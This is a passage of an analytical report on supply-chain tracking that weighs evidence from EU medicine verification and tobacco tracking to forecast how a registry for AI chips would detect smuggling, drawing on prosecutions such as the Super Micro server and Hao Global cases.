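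A warning helps only if the person who gets it acts on it. According to Donnelly, the FDA told another distributor, Scripts Wholesale, in early 2021 that one of its suppliers was under investigation. Two days later, Scripts sold a pharmacy its remaining 370 bottles of Gilead medicine from that supplier. A better database would have made no difference, because Scripts already had the information. A check at the pharmacy's own counter could have warned the pharmacy directly.

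### Does the European system deter, or is there little to catch?

The low European count has three possible explanations. The European Commission believes that the rules have raised the cost of falsification and keep illegal products in illegal channels, which would mean that criminals have given up on pharmacies. It may also be that few criminals were trying to sell to European pharmacies in the first place, or that the system misses most of the fakes.

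Each would produce the same number of confirmed cases. The table uses invented figures for a year with two confirmed cases.

| Explanation | Attempts without the system | Attempts it deters | Attempts that go ahead | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system deters | 200 | 196 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| There was little to catch | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The system misses most fakes | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2 | 198 |

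The American cases give some support to the idea that compulsory scanning deters fraud. The United States is a rich country with no compulsory scan at the pharmacy counter, and criminals have sold fake and secondhand medicines through licensed firms there. But high American prices also make this fraud unusually tempting. The discounts in Gilead's complaint imply a list price of roughly $4,200 for a bottle of Biktarvy, and a collector can buy one from a patient for cash. Europeans generally pay much less for patented drugs, so the same fraud would earn less there even without scanning.

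Wholesalers and pharmacists agreed with the national authorities that the supply chain had been safe before the EU rules, but all of them supervised or worked in that chain. An American pharmacist might also have called the US supply chain safe in July 2020, when Safe Chain was already selling black-market bottles. Still, the EMA's early count of about five potential cases a year is also low, and a system that began in 2019 can't have deterred criminals in 2011.

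Low prevalence therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the low count, with deterrence also contributing. This conclusion is weak because authorities had fewer ways of noticing a fake before 2019. The many fakes on unauthorised websites don't show which explanation is right, since criminals may have moved there because pharmacies became too difficult to sell through, or may always have preferred customers without scanners.

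### What data would separate the two

The Commission wants standard reporting of suspected and confirmed cases, which would help track future trends but would not fill in the missing years. National authorities could also reopen their files from 2011 to 2018 and apply today's definition of a confirmed case. Deterrence would be a much more plausible explanation for today's low numbers if cases were far more common then, but if they were nearly as rare, there would be little decline to explain.

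Comparing countries and products under different rules is another way to test whether the alerts deter criminals. If they do, more fakes should have gone to the six member states that still let pharmacists override alerts in March 2024 than to similar countries with stricter rules. Criminals should also have moved towards expensive medicines that don't need a code. Investigators would have to look equally hard in each group, or the comparison would mostly measure their effort.

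Police and customs officers could record whether the fakes they seize carry a working identifier. A counterfeiter who sells only through a website has little reason to copy valid codes, so a large seizure of fakes with codes from genuine packs would suggest that someone still hoped to get them past a pharmacist.

The most direct way to measure how common fakes are is to buy medicines from pharmacies at random and test them in a laboratory, whether or not they set off an alert, but this works poorly when fakes are very rare. If inspectors test n packs and find no fakes, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. With 30,000 clean packs, that limit is one in 10,000, which could still mean a million fakes among 10 billion packs a year. To rule out more than 1,000 fakes, inspectors would need about 30 million clean packs. They would do better to sample expensive cancer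 drugs and packs that have passed through several wholesalers, though the result would then apply only to those.

### Why confirmed cases do not give a detection rate

The detection rate is the number of fakes caught divided by the total number caught and missed. Confirmed cases give only the number caught. In the table above, two confirmed cases correspond to a detection rate of 50% in the first two rows and 1% in the third.

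The Safe Chain case shows how far complaints can understate the number of falsified drugs, in this case by a factor of thousands. According to Gilead Sciences, Safe Chain learned in August 2020 that a bottle from a Connecticut supplier was counterfeit. It then bought over 8,000 more bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines from that supplier before revealing the supplier's name in February 2021. During those months, pharmacies reported three counterfeit bottles from the supplier, about one for every 2,700 bought. Patients could notice the wrong tablets, but a secondhand bottle with the right tablets would have looked normal to most of them. Gilead found the rest by collecting sales records.

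The unit of counting adds to the confusion. The Safe Chain affair could be counted as one investigation, 28,000 bottles bought by the Boyds or 85,247 bottles sold by the whole ring. A country can also report more cases without detecting more if it splits one investigation into several cases.

Comparing two independent ways of finding fakes can help estimate the total number, including those that both missed. Suppose that alerts expose 10 falsified batches in a year and laboratory tests of seized or returned packs also expose 10. If five batches are on both lists, the tests found half of the batches that the alerts exposed, so they probably found about half of all falsified batches, which would make the total about 20. If only one batch is on both lists, the estimated total rises to 100. The general formula for the total is ab/m, where a and b are the numbers of batches on the two lists and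 m is the number on both.

The method is reliable only if being on one list does not make a batch more likely to be on the other. Crude fakes may well turn up on both, which would make the estimate too low. With about two confirmed cases a year, the overlap would often be zero, and the formula would then give no answer. A test with dummy packs would therefore be a more practical way to measure detection.

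## Market estimates: whether tobacco tracking reduced illicit trade

Tobacco researchers have a better chance than medicines regulators of measuring undetected illicit trade, because illicit cigarettes are common enough to turn up in litter and in surveys of smokers. Joossens and Roman write that countries that track tobacco urgently need to demonstrate that their systems work against illicit trade. The main European sources don't settle whether tracking has reduced that trade. The European Commission thinks that tracking probably helped, while the EU's auditors say that no reliable estimate of the illicit market exists. A KPMG study funded by Philip Morris puts the illicit share at its highest in more than a decade.

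### Four ways to count illicit cigarettes

Seizures are the easiest evidence to obtain, since officials record them anyway. In operations that involved OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, authorities seized just over 427 million cigarettes worldwide, according to OLAF figures that the European Court of Auditors cites. The number seized depends on both the number smuggled and the share that officers catch, so it could double because smuggling doubled or because officers became twice as good at finding the goods. A tracking system that helps customs officers could therefore raise seizures while reducing smuggling. No EU law requires member states to collect full data on illicit tobacco, and the auditors suspect that some seizures appear under the wrong year.

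Researchers can also collect empty packs from the street and work out which ones escaped local tax. *Estimating the Size of Illicit Tobacco Market in Lithuania* describes one such survey, which began in September 2019. The researchers randomly chose 65 towns and cities, then 358 polling districts within them, and collected packs along one route in each district. They classed 28.9% of the packs as illicit, more than other methods had suggested. Nine in ten of the illicit packs came from Belarus, most of them from one state-owned factory.

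The survey's margin of error, 1.2 percentage points either way, covers only random sampling error. The survey collects packs discarded on the street, so it misses those thrown away at home. Foreign packs that travellers bought legally can raise the estimate, while good counterfeits lower it because they look like legal packs. A tax stamp doesn't prove that a pack is legal either. In Lithuania, 93.6% of the legal packs had one, but so did 76% of the illegal ones. Together with the overall illicit share, these figures imply that about a quarter of all stamped packs were illicit. An inspector has to check who issued the stamp and whether it is real.

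In surveys, smokers report what they smoke, where they bought it and how much they paid. Some interviewers also ask to see the pack. These surveys tend to underestimate illicit trade because people who buy from smugglers may lie or refuse to take part, and people who buy convincing fakes don't know they are fake.

The fourth method subtracts taxed sales from the number of cigarettes that smokers say they smoke, so small errors in either number can change the result greatly. Suppose smokers report 100 billion cigarettes and taxed sales are 90 billion, which leaves a gap of 10 billion. If smokers left out a tenth of what they smoked, true consumption was about 111 billion and the gap is about 21 billion.

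New products complicate the calculation further. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026), EU cigarette sales fell by 24.7% between 2012 and 2023, while the share of people who smoke fell from 28% to 24%. If population is held constant, sales per smoker fell by about 12%. Some smokers may have switched to illicit cigarettes, but others may have smoked less or moved to heated tobacco. Sales of heated tobacco grew over the same period from almost nothing to about 49 billion sticks, more than KPMG's estimate of the EU's illicit cigarette market.

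A biased method can still measure a trend reasonably well if its bias stays constant. Combining methods is better, as a 2020 Commission study recommended. The auditors found that the Commission had not produced an independent estimate since then. Only four of the member states they surveyed had official data for estimating their own markets, and others relied on industry-funded studies.

| | Finding | Main weakness |
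|---|---|---|
| European Commission, April 2026 | A long-term decline continued after tracking began in 2019 | No estimate of what would have happened without tracking |
| European Court of Auditors, September 2026 | No independent and reliable estimate of the market exists | Does not measure the market itself |
| KPMG, for 2025 | Illicit cigarettes made up 10.3% of EU consumption | A cigarette company pays for it |

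### A trend that did not change

The Commission's evaluation found "no significant change" in the trend of illicit trade in Europe after 2019. The Commission inferred that the earlier decline had continued and that the tracking system had "likely" helped maintain it.

A simple way to test for such a change is to fit a line with a possible bend in 2019:

illicit trade in year t = a + b × t + c × (years since 2019)

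Here b is the yearly change before tracking, and c is the extra yearly change afterwards. The last term is zero before 2019. If tracking sped up the decline, c should be negative. Finding no significant change means the estimate of c is not significantly different from zero.

The most natural reading is that tracking made no visible difference. Tracking could have helped only if the decline would otherwise have slowed. That may be true, especially if illegal factories were already spreading. But according to its methods annex, the evaluation did not construct a scenario without the EU rules, so it offers no evidence that the decline would have slowed.

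The result also doesn't prove that tracking failed. There are only a few yearly figures after 2019, and the pandemic disrupted travel and trade during part of that time, so a moderate improvement could easily go undetected.

The finding comes from a 2025 report by Vardavas, one of four outside experts the Commission hired. Vardavas reviewed the literature and used countries' reports under the tobacco treaties, EU opinion surveys, and commercial data from Statista and the market research company Euromonitor. *Tobacco Taxes and Illicit Trade in the EU*, a policy note from the Vienna economics institute wiiw, recommends using Euromonitor's data with caution and checking them against independent studies where possible.

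The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the draft evaluation a negative opinion in December 2025. It said that the conclusions on effectiveness should not go beyond the evidence, and it asked for clearer lessons about traceability. The concluding chapter of the final version doesn't repeat the claim that tracking helped to sustain the decline. It mentions the tracking system only as one of several that have taken a lot of resources to run, and so does the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU)* (2026).

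### What the system costs the authorities

The evaluation gives no separate cost for tracking. Twelve member states supplied full figures for all their work under the EU's tobacco product and advertising rules. They averaged 29.2 full-time equivalent staff and €730,000 in spending a year. That comes to €25,000 per post, which seems low for a group that includes Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The European Commission multiplies the average spending by 27 to get about €19.7 million a year for the whole EU.

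This leaves out the Commission's own work, such as vetting the companies that store the data and supervising the contract for the central repository. The Commission calls the system "very resource-intensive" and warns that extending it to e-cigarettes would add considerably to the burden. The manufacturers' costs are also missing, because few companies gave figures and nobody could verify them. National authorities seem happier. Ten of them rated the efficiency of their work under the rules, and they rated tracking as one of the most efficient areas.

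The evaluation found the EU's tobacco rules as a whole highly cost-effective, but the benefits it counts come from people smoking less, so this finding is weak evidence about tracking. The Commission estimates that illicit tobacco costs €13 billion a year in lost tax, a figure the auditors treat with caution. If tracking recovered about 0.15% of that, it would cover the €19.7 million that national authorities spend on all the rules together. No survey of packs or smokers could detect such a small change, so tracking could be worth its cost to national authorities without anyone being able to prove it. It would have to recover more to cover companies' costs as well.

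### How much weight the KPMG figures can bear

KPMG estimates that people in the EU smoked 41.8 billion illicit cigarettes in 2025 (EU Reporter, 2026), up from 38.9 billion in 2024. The auditors advise readers to interpret the study with caution and note that several stakeholders have criticised it.

Cigarette companies benefit from high estimates of illicit trade, which they can use to argue against taxes. The Lithuanian researchers write that the threat of illicit trade has been used for decades to weaken tobacco control in their country. A speaker quoted by EU Reporter made the argument again, blaming the 2024 figures on "excessive taxation" in France and the Netherlands. None of this shows that KPMG's numbers are wrong. Oxford Economics' *An economic assessment of the drivers of the illicit cigarette trade* (2026) gives a very similar figure for 2024, 39.2 billion, but this supports KPMG's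 estimate only if the two consultancies used separate data.

The illicit share rose partly because the legal market shrank. Oxford Economics puts the share at 9.2% in 2024, which implies a total market of about 426 billion cigarettes. KPMG puts it at 10.3% in 2025, which implies about 406 billion. If the total had stayed at 426 billion, the same number of illicit cigarettes would have made up 9.8% of the market in 2025. On this rough comparison, which mixes two sources, nearly half of the increase came from people smoking fewer cigarettes overall.

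Falling legal sales raise the illicit share of the market even when illicit sales are constant, and this effect is larger over longer periods. Legal cigarette consumption in the EU has fallen by 44% in twenty years, according to Eunews (2026). If a country's legal sales fell from 100 to 56 while its illicit sales stayed at 6, the illicit share would rise from 5.7% to 9.7%.

The EU total also depends heavily on the estimate for France. The speaker in EU Reporter put France's illicit consumption at 18.7 billion cigarettes in 2024, almost half of the EU's. A 10% error in that figure would change the EU total by 1.9 billion, compared with an increase of 2.9 billion from 2024 to 2025.

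The decline reported by the Commission and the record high reported by KPMG can both be roughly right. Much of the market data in the Commission's evaluation ends in 2023, whereas KPMG's record is for 2025, so illicit trade may have fallen for years and then risen. The two findings may also rest on different measures, since the number of illicit cigarettes can fall while their share of the market rises, if the whole market shrinks faster. An independent estimate could show which explanation is correct, but the auditors were still calling for one in their report, published on 8 September 2026 according to The Sofia Globe's *European auditors*.

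### Packs that never enter the records

The type of illicit cigarette matters more than the total number when judging whether tracking works. Eunews reports that counterfeits now make up 44% of the illicit market as estimated by KPMG, up by more than 20% in a year. The centre of the trade has moved from Eastern Europe to France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where criminals make cigarettes close to their customers.

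If the 44% applies to the EU and the 20% refers to the number of cigarettes, counterfeits grew from about 15 billion to 18 billion, while other illicit cigarettes stayed at 23 or 24 billion. Counterfeits would then account for the whole increase, and they mostly come from illegal factories outside the tracking system.

These factories can be very large. Belgian authorities closed one in 2025 whose four lines, running at full capacity day and night, could have made as many cigarettes in about 14 months as KPMG estimated for the entire EU in 2025. It surely made far fewer, but a handful of such sites, or the closure of one, could change the European total.

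The total can therefore rise even if tracking does its job. The table uses invented figures, in billions of cigarettes.

| | Before tracking | After tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine packs diverted from legal trade | 15 | 9 |
| Foreign brands smuggled in | 15 | 15 |
| Packs from illegal factories | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 42 |

In this example, diversion falls by 40% but the market still grows. Tracking's effect depends on why the factories expanded. If high prices and cheap machinery would have drawn criminals into manufacturing anyway, tracking prevented 6 billion illicit cigarettes. If criminals started making cigarettes because they could no longer get genuine ones, tracking moved the trade to illegal factories without shrinking it. Those factories would be easier to raid than the earlier source because they are inside the EU, but governments would still lose the tax.

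Some illegal manufacturers also imitate the official markings. According to ITSA, KPMG reported that authorities had found counterfeits with false tax stamps and working QR codes. ITSA, whose members make tax stamps, argues that a stamp, unlike a purely digital code, can be authenticated in court. But those counterfeits had fake stamps too, so neither marking helps much unless somebody examines it.

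Tracking data may help find illegal packs indirectly. *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* proposes applying spatial statistics to the EU's records of legal supply to locate illicit sellers, including those whose products were never in the legal chain. For example, if deliveries to tobacconists drop sharply in one town but not in similar towns nearby, an illegal seller may have moved in. Other explanations, such as a new discount shop across the border, would have to be ruled out.

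### Separating tracking from taxes and enforcement

None of these estimates isolates the effect of tracking. A study would have to control for everything else that changed at the same time, and researchers disagree about which changes matter. Oxford Economics calls taxes one of the main drivers of illicit trade and says that effective enforcement can contain it. *Global health 2050*, which supports secure tracking systems, disputes the role of taxes and argues that large-scale smuggling happens only when the tobacco industry actively participates.

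Its main example is Canada in the mid-1990s, when international companies organised smuggling from the United States. Canada responded by temporarily cutting its tobacco taxes, and smokers consumed about 30 to 40 billion more cigarettes than they otherwise would have. Because smuggling affected the tax, the case complicates simple comparisons of taxes and smuggling. If a country introduced tracking in the same year as such a tax cut, a later fall in smuggling could come from either.

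A better design compares places that adopt a policy with places that don't. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of smoke-free legislation on the illegal cigarette trade in China*, studied a different policy in this way. They combined records of tobacco seizures in nearly 300 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2016 with a fixed-effects model, which removes the lasting differences between cities so that a city with a busy port doesn't distort the result. For tracking, the basic calculation would be:

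effect = (change where tracking began) − (change where it did not)

Suppose the illicit share falls from 20% to 14% in a country that starts tracking, and from 18% to 15% in a similar country that doesn't. A before-and-after study of the first country would attribute all six points to tracking, while a comparison of the two countries would attribute only three. Seizures would be a poor measure of illicit trade in such a study because tracking is supposed to change how many smuggled cigarettes officers catch.

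The same caution applies to national systems outside the EU, such as the tracked tax stamps that Kenya put out to tender in 2012. A later fall in the illicit share of the market is evidence for the stamps only if the study also accounts for new taxes, border checks and prosecutions.

The comparison is difficult because every EU member state began tracking cigarettes on the same day. KPMG covers 38 European countries, and some of those outside the EU could serve as a comparison, but their taxes and borders differ. Researchers could also compare cigarettes with cigars and pipe tobacco, which the EU began to track only in 2024. But smugglers have less interest in pipe tobacco, so its market may not show what would have happened to cigarettes without tracking.

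Even a well-designed survey can miss a useful effect. If Lithuania repeated its pack survey with the same precision, the illicit share would have to change by about 1.7 percentage points for researchers to be reasonably sure the change was real. A fall from 28.9% to 27.5% would remove about one in twenty illicit packs, but the survey couldn't reliably distinguish it from chance.

The auditors want the Commission to establish a harmonised method for regular estimates by 2029. That is too late to measure the market before tracking began, and slightly too late to measure it before May 2028, when larger firms face a shorter reporting deadline. If the surveys started by 2027, researchers would at least have a baseline for judging whether faster reporting helps.

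## Comparison with AI chips: what the drug and tobacco evidence can predict

A chip registry is still only a proposal, so it has no audits, alert rates or seizure counts. Forecasts have to rely on evidence from medicines and tobacco, some of which applies to chips better than the rest. Data-entry error rates may be fairly similar, because clerks and software make similar mistakes in most industries. But the success of scanning medicines at the pharmacy counter does not predict similar success with chips, because the buyer of a smuggled chip often knows where it came from and does not want to report it.

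### Packs and chips side by side

| | Medicines in the EU | Cigarettes in the EU | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units a year | 10 billion packs | About 18 billion legal packs | Millions |
| Value of one unit | A few euros to several thousand | A few euros | About $25,000 for an Nvidia H100 |
| Makers | Many | Four large companies and some smaller ones | Two or three that matter |
| Resellers and owners | 4,200 wholesalers, 124,000 pharmacies | Wholesalers and hundreds of thousands of shops | Server builders, distributors, brokers and cloud firms |
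| Working life | One use, within a few years | One use, usually within months | Several years, with repairs and resales |
| Last holder's interest in the check | Pharmacist wants it to work | Smoker rarely cares | Buyer of a smuggled chip wants it to fail |
| Reach of the records | Up to export | Up to export, then requests under the treaty | Has to extend to every country where chips may go |

The cigarette figure follows from KPMG's estimate for 2025, which implies that people in the EU smoked about 364 billion legal cigarettes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the cost of a cluster of 32 H100s at $1.6 million. The chips alone, without the servers and network, cost about $25,000 each.

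An H100 costs about $25,000, so a registry can afford elaborate checks. Spending $100 to locate a packet of cigarettes would cost far more than the packet is worth, but $100 is only 0.4% of the price of an H100.

The small number of chip makers should also help. Before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a possible American chip registry and found that Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. The government could therefore get the first record of nearly every such chip from two or three companies. In Europe, by contrast, two-fifths of drug manufacturers had not connected to the medicines system five months after it started. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, and that the advantage of having so few makers may be gone before the more ambitious hardware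 controls are ready.

A chip registry would probably work very well at the factory and less well after each resale. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported. American drug tracing has also had the most difficulty at the far end of the supply chain, among small pharmacies.

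### Tobacco's crime, medicine's paperwork

Tobacco is the closer parallel in purpose, since chip smuggling is diversion, like the container trade in cigarettes in the 1990s, and the maker gets paid whether or not its products are diverted. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China, then conceded 19 months later that it had happened. This does not prove that Nvidia knew about the smuggling earlier, and Nvidia did put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the blocked inspections. But a government that relied on the maker's word would have believed for those 19 months that there was no smuggling to find.

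Medicines are a better guide than tobacco to record-keeping for chips. The DSCSA requires independent firms to document every change of ownership of an individual package, which is roughly what a chip registry would do. Pharmacies also return drugs, and wholesalers resell them, much as data centres return faulty chips or sell old ones. Cigarettes mostly move by the case and in one direction, towards the consumer. The medicine systems also have the best published error rates. However, officials can search the EU's tobacco database directly, which makes it a useful comparison for a chip registry in that respect.

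The machines that make cigarettes may be an even closer parallel. Like a chip, such a machine is expensive, lasts for years, passes from owner to owner and matters because of what people make with it. The Protocol's licensing rules for these machines are a good model for a law, but many EU countries have no such rules yet, so there is little evidence about how well they work.

When genuine cigarettes became harder to divert, criminals could make their own, but smugglers can't make their own H100s. A Chinese company that can't get smuggled chips is more likely to rent permitted ones abroad. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies already train AI models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and that a US rule of 16 November restricts chip exports to such places. Tracking a chip's location wouldn't reveal that a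 Chinese company is renting it, because the chip stays at its recorded location. Tracking could therefore reduce smuggling much more than it reduces China's use of the chips.

### A chip can answer a question

The code on a carton is only printed, but a chip can sign a fresh challenge with its secret key, as it would for a location ping. Someone who photographs the chip or records an earlier reply can't answer the next challenge.

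This removes much of the problem the European medicines system exists to solve. Copied codes would be almost useless to a chip smuggler if the registry records the chip's key and inspectors test it. If inspectors only read the label on the outside of a server, they are relying on a printed code that can be copied.

An opponent with a good laboratory might extract the key from the chip. Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic, especially when the opponent is another state. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

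Another limit is that a boxed chip has no power, so it cannot respond to queries. Huang told the senators that data centres often keep Nvidia's chips boxed for weeks or months before setting them up. Until then, inspectors have to rely on labels, or open the boxes and switch on some of the servers.

### Years after the first sale

The record of a medicine can end when the patient collects it, and the record of a cigarette pack can end when it reaches the shop. A chip's record starts to become useful around the time the chip reaches its first buyer. The registry has to record what happens to it after that, including a warranty repair, a cloud company's bankruptcy, a sale to a smaller firm and eventual scrapping.

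Old chips are still worth tracking. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Prosecutors in Florida allege that a group exported 400 of them to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Rahman simulated how a developer might evade limits on AI training by spreading the work over many small sites. The A100 was often the best choice because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory. In one scenario, 31,250 A100s at 625 sites took less than two years to match the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. This training run was only simulated, but it suggests that the unregistered chips sold before any registry starts could matter for longer than Shavit expected.

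Disposal would be a loophole, because an owner could report 500 chips as scrap and then sell them. This is hardly a problem for a drug repository, because an expired carton is worth nothing, but someone may still buy a six-year-old chip. Under the Protocol, officials watch the destruction of cigarette machines for much the same reason.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Super Micro Computer built the servers, though the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the company. A broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in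 court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, is still at large, and prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported. The claims below against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. They say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

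Most of the paperwork would have looked normal, because there were purchase orders, deliveries and serial numbers for real servers. The statement about who would use them was false. The EU tobacco system has the same weak point, since a wholesaler can sell a case to a smuggler and enter a tobacconist's code. The false statement also resembles the forged histories of the HIV medicines, although the servers themselves were new and genuine.

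In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 of the servers, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department visit that December, Sun and others allegedly moved serial-number labels onto replicas. An auditor who checked the labels against a list could therefore miss the replicas.

The Justice Department does not say in its announcement what first raised suspicion. Surveillance cameras recorded the work on the labels, and investigators describe encrypted messages about quantities and destinations. Both are good evidence for a prosecution, but a registry would have contained neither. The case had a quick political effect. A House committee advanced the Chip Security Act a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) noted.

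### A company that woke up after ten years

The facts are firmer in the other case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

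Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024. It then started buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina while its office was vacant, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. American drug law allows firms to trade only with authorised partners. A similar rule for chips might have stopped Hao Global, or at least forced it to find a licensed firm willing to lend its name, as Safe Chain allegedly did.

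The purchases were real, as were the bank transfers of more than $50 million that, according to the charges, came from China. The shipping papers allegedly misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Prosecutors also charged two other men in connection with the network. They allege that one man's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the other man discussed using a false story to recover equipment the authorities had detained. Both men are presumed innocent. Officials seized more than $50 million worth of chips. The department does not say how the inquiry began.

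Hsu's case shows a gap in the Chip Security Act. The bill exempts chips inside the United States, where Hao Global bought its chips. If the exporter describes them as something else when shipping them abroad, the government may never learn that the duty to track them has begun.

Other prosecutions also involve false papers and third countries. A Californian whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 allegedly used both to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore seemed valid at departure, because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. An export record can be accurate on the day goods leave without showing where they will be a month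 later.

| Check | Super Micro servers (alleged) | Hao Global |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry for each sale | Would probably have looked normal | Would have shown a dormant firm buying thousands of chips |
| Visit and count | Took place, and replicas passed | Would have found a vacant office |
| Electronic challenge during a visit | Replicas could not have answered | Chips would have been missing |
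| Remote ping | Would have stayed unanswered or shown a wrong location | The same, if chips sold in America could answer pings |

An electronic challenge would need only a small sample when diversion is on this scale. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege in another case that 74 of 130 servers went to China. Suppose that the other 56 were still on site and an inspector picked five of the 130 serial numbers at random. The chance that all five servers would be there is

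56/130 × 55/129 × 54/128 × 53/127 × 52/126 ≈ 1.3%

Inspectors might have to test millions of packs of medicine to find rare fakes. A smuggler who diverts half of an order of AI chips is much easier to catch, as long as the inspector chooses which serial numbers to check and verifies each server's identity.

The tobacco treaty suggests another test, which is whether sales match demand. For AI chips, sales can be checked against the customer's power supply. Based on Rahman's figures, each H100 with its share of the server costs about $41,000, so $2.5 billion would buy some 61,000 chips. If each needs 1.3 kilowatts, they need about 80 megawatts in total, enough for a large data centre. A customer with a warehouse and no such power supply can't be using them. It might still be waiting for a building, so the test is a reason to ask questions and proves nothing by itself. But it is a better test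 than its tobacco equivalent, because a power connection is easier to measure than a country's demand for a brand of cigarettes.

### A registry in numbers

A registry's value depends on how many wrong entries it produces for each smuggled chip. The prosecutions give a rough minimum estimate of the amount of smuggling. At Rahman's prices, the $510 million and $300 million worth of servers, Hsu's $160 million worth of chips and the 400 A100s come to about 26,000 chips. Some of these never left the United States, and the cases cover more than one year. Newer chips cost more, which would lower the count, but the total includes only schemes that investigators found.

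The example below makes these assumptions, which are round numbers and not measurements:

- Makers sell 10 million registered chips a year, and each changes owner three times before it reaches its data centre.
- Another 20 million older chips are in use, and owners resell one in 20 of them each year.
- Smugglers divert 50,000 chips a year, or one for every 200 new ones.
- Honest firms make mistakes at the same rate per transfer as European medicine scans set off alerts.
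- One smuggled chip in ten causes a mismatch in the records, because the smugglers falsify the rest competently.

New chips account for 30 million transfers a year and older ones for 1 million, so the registry handles 31 million.

| Error rate | Honest mismatches a year | Honest mismatches per smuggled chip | Share of all mismatches that involve smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Europe at the start, 2019) | 1,860,000 | 37 | 0.3% |
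| 0.17% (Europe, 2023) | 52,700 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.08% (Europe, December 2025) | 24,800 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 3,100 | 0.06 | 62% |

At Europe's latest error rate, about one mismatch in six would involve a smuggled chip. For European medicines, about one alert in 5.6 million involved a known fake. The difference is almost entirely because smuggled chips in this example are far more common than known fake medicines. The result holds under fairly large changes in the assumptions. With only 5,000 smuggled chips a year, one mismatch in 50 would still involve a smuggled chip.

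It no longer holds if the last assumption changes. If every smuggler files consistent records, as the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly tried to do, no smuggled chip causes a mismatch and all 24,800 mismatches have innocent causes. Cleaner data would not help. The registry would then be useful mainly as a list of what inspectors should find at each address.

A system of pings produces a different kind of false alarm, because chips don't ping until someone plugs them in. If 4 million of the new chips go abroad each year and spend an average of two months in their boxes, about 670,000 legitimate chips are silent at any moment, or 13 for every chip smuggled that year. Silence becomes more informative with time. If nearly all buyers install their chips within six months, a chip that has been silent for a year is worth inspecting. A lack of activity is less informative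 for a carton of tablets, which can legitimately sit on a shelf until it expires.

### Who would pay, and who would investigate

Cost is a weaker objection for chips than it was for packs, because each chip is worth so much more. If tracking cost $50 over a chip's life, tracking 10 million chips would cost $500 million, but $50 is only 0.2% of the price of an H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location software would require little technical change.

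The burden would fall unevenly around this average, as it did among American pharmacies. A large cloud company can add a field to its inventory system, but a broker that handles 40 second-hand servers a year has to buy software, learn the rules and chase its suppliers for missing data. The experience with drugs suggests that such small firms will comply late and that governments will be tempted to exempt them. Exempting them was a tolerable risk for medicines, but a chip exemption would cover the part of the trade that smugglers can most easily enter.

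The government also needs people to review the results. Convergence Analysis called the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, severely underfunded. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so limited that stopping smuggling had been almost impossible. In the example, the 24,800 honest mismatches would lead to about 3,100 inquiries if they came in whole servers of eight chips. If each inquiry took two working days, 28 people would need a year to complete them. Congressional budget analysts expect the Chip Security Act to cost $12 million over six years, which would pay for ten people over that period at $200,000 a year each.

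Companies could do most of this work themselves, as drug manufacturers do when they explain European alerts, but they would then decide which of their own customers to report.

### "Untested", and what Nvidia told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new" and "untested". Representative Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

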